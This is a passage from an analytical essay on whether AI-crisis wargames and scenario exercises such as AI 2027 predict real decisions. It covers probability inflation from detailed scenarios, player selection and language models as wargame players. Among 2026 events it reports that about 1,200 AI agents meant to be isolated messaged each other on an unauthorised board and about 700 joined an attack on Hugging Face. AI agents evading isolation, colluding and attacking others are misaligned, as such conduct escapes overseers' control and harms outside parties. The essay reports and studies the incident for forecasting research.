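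Adding detail to a scenario can raise people's estimates of its probability when it should lower them. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the next year. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. Estimates for the invasion scenario were about three times as high, although every future that fits it also fits the simpler one.

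Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found a similar problem with scenario exercises. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts thought through detailed scenarios for a country's future. They judged so many outcomes plausible that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest in experts who were open to many points of view, although they were otherwise the better forecasters.

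Scenarios can still help by drawing attention to an outcome that an expert had wrongly ignored. But when a scenario changes someone's estimate, it is hard to tell by asking them whether it corrected the estimate or inflated it.

**Example – Four endings after four sessions**

In an example with invented numbers, an author gives four possible endings probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The author then watches four sessions, each of which happens to end differently, and reconsiders each ending separately. The new estimates are 45%, 40%, 35% and 25%, which add up to 145%.

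Dividing each estimate by 1.45 brings the total back to 100%, giving 31%, 28%, 24% and 17%. The least likely ending is still up from 10% to 17%, largely because the author watched it happen.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the AI 2027 story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He accepts that a vaguer story would be more likely to be true, but thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely.

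That is a good defence of writing a detailed story, but it does not cover the judgement about what to put in it. Kokotajlo became less doubtful about the grand treaty in the 2026 scenario because similar things happen "quite often" in the exercises. He may have been using a frequency he had observed across dozens of sessions, or he may have been remembering the most striking ones. A count of sessions with and without such a treaty would show which.

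Recording predictions before play would help here too, especially if a colleague who did not attend reviewed any change. A simpler remedy seems not to work. Green and Armstrong tried to make some students consider the alternatives more carefully by asking them to imagine 100 similar conflicts and say how many would end in each way. These students were right 33% of the time, the same as students who just picked the most likely outcome.

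### Whether it matters who plays

If a game's result depends on who plays, the players have to resemble the real decision makers. Armstrong recommends choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, though there is little evidence that this improves accuracy.

Green ran two small comparisons. In eight of the 17 Zenith Investment groups, he gave the chairman's role to students who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial and planning roles to students who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. In the Nurses Dispute, he recruited two groups of people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither group reached agreement in an hour and a half, while most student groups finished within an hour. When Green asked the experienced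 groups how the talks would have ended, both named the real decision. Across all 22 groups, 18 predicted the decision correctly.

With so few groups, Green could have missed a large effect. His results are still a reason not to dismiss a session just because the players were students. The case for experts is stronger when a role depends on facts that a short briefing can't supply, such as what a President can legally order.

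#### Language models as players

Organisers can also use large language models as players. The most direct comparison with experts is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which 214 national security experts in teams and language models played the same game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed on how to respond but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the researchers asked a model to simulate a team's discussion, the simulated players agreed with each other far too easily.

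The models also failed to play different kinds of people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. An organiser who used such a model to play both a cautious and a reckless President would have got much the same decisions from both.

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, got a different result in a more open game. Lamparth's players chose from menus of prepared options, while Hogan and Brennen let the models describe any action. Models played the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which both claimed the same province. A "dove" had instructions to avoid war at all costs, and a "hawk" to put a national goal first, even if that required starting a war. Each game covered one year in a single move.

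| Leaders | Games that led to armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| A dove in Azuristan, a hawk in Crimsonia | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The difference between one war and four could easily be chance, but the jump to 14 is very unlikely to be. The jump shows that the instructions influence the outcome, which is not very surprising because the hawks had permission to start a war. The 70% rate of war may not hold for real crises between two hawkish leaders. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities, and they did not compare the models with human players.

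A language model also moderated the game. It was prompted to include unexpected consequences when it combined both leaders' plans into a story of what happened next. The moderator, as well as the leaders, may therefore have contributed to some of the wars.

Both studies are from 2024, and newer models may play very differently. Their main lesson for an author is that games played by models are cheap and repeatable, so one instruction can be changed while everything else stays the same, which human sessions rarely allow. But running a game 1,000 times with one model is closer to asking one unusual person 1,000 times than to assembling 1,000 players.

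### Decisions made in 2026

Real companies and governments have since made decisions like those in the exercises:

- **Pauses.** OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

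- **The White House accord.** President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

- **The dialogue with China.** The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

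- **Coordination between AI agents.** In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

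Each has some counterpart in reported play:

| Event | Closest report from play | Main difference | Prediction from play published beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses by companies | A loose pause at The Curve | Companies paused some of their own work, without a deal between rivals | None known |
| White House accord | Governments sometimes leave power to the leading company | The government asked for controls but did not make them binding | None known |
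| US–China dialogue | Pauses and treaties in some sessions | The two countries agreed to talk, not to slow down | None known |
| Coordination between agents | Communication between rival AIs in Adler's session | The agents belonged to one company | None known |

The matches are loose enough that other events would have fitted too. If the President had seized OpenAI's data centres instead of signing an accord, an author could have cited sessions in which American AI projects merged. Reported sessions also include pauses, wars and passive governments, so most news about AI will resemble something in them.

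**Example – How much a loose match is worth**

An author is undecided about whether the exercises predict real decisions and gives this a 50% chance. If they do, there is a 90% chance that some session included a pause. Even if they do not, there is a 60% chance, because almost any group of people playing an AI crisis will discuss one. (These numbers are invented.)

Learning that a real company has paused then raises the author's confidence only from 50% to 60% (0.45 divided by 0.75). If the author had predicted the month and the company, with only a 5% chance of being right by luck, a correct prediction would have raised it far more.

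The comparison is weaker still because the players start after the theft of a superhuman coder's weights. Neither such a coder nor such a theft was publicly established when companies and governments made these decisions in 2026. A President who is content with a voluntary accord might act very differently after a theft, so the accord does not show whether the players behaved realistically.

The July incident is most relevant to the dispute over whether many copies of an AI should count as one agent. The agents worked together without permission, which supports treating copies as a group, although about 500 did not join the attack. All the agents were taking part in the same company's tests, so the incident is little evidence about copies that work for different people.

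### The authors' own grading

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened. The project estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track.

The graded predictions are about technology and business. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company's annual revenue would reach $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. Its descriptions of AI agents as impressive but unreliable were also accurate.

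None of this tests the exercises. The grading stops at the end of 2025, long before the published start state, so it does not cover any of the government decisions in 2027. It also does not mention the exercises.

AI 2027 put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but the project's current estimate of the gap between the leading American companies is closer to zero to two months. A commenter doubted that any company could be called the leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas. A session that gives one chief executive a clear lead therefore puts that player in a more comfortable position than any real chief executive seems to be in.

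In AI 2027, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence fits within 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project puts it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Players who follow the original schedule have less than half as long to negotiate a treaty as they would under the project's revised estimate.
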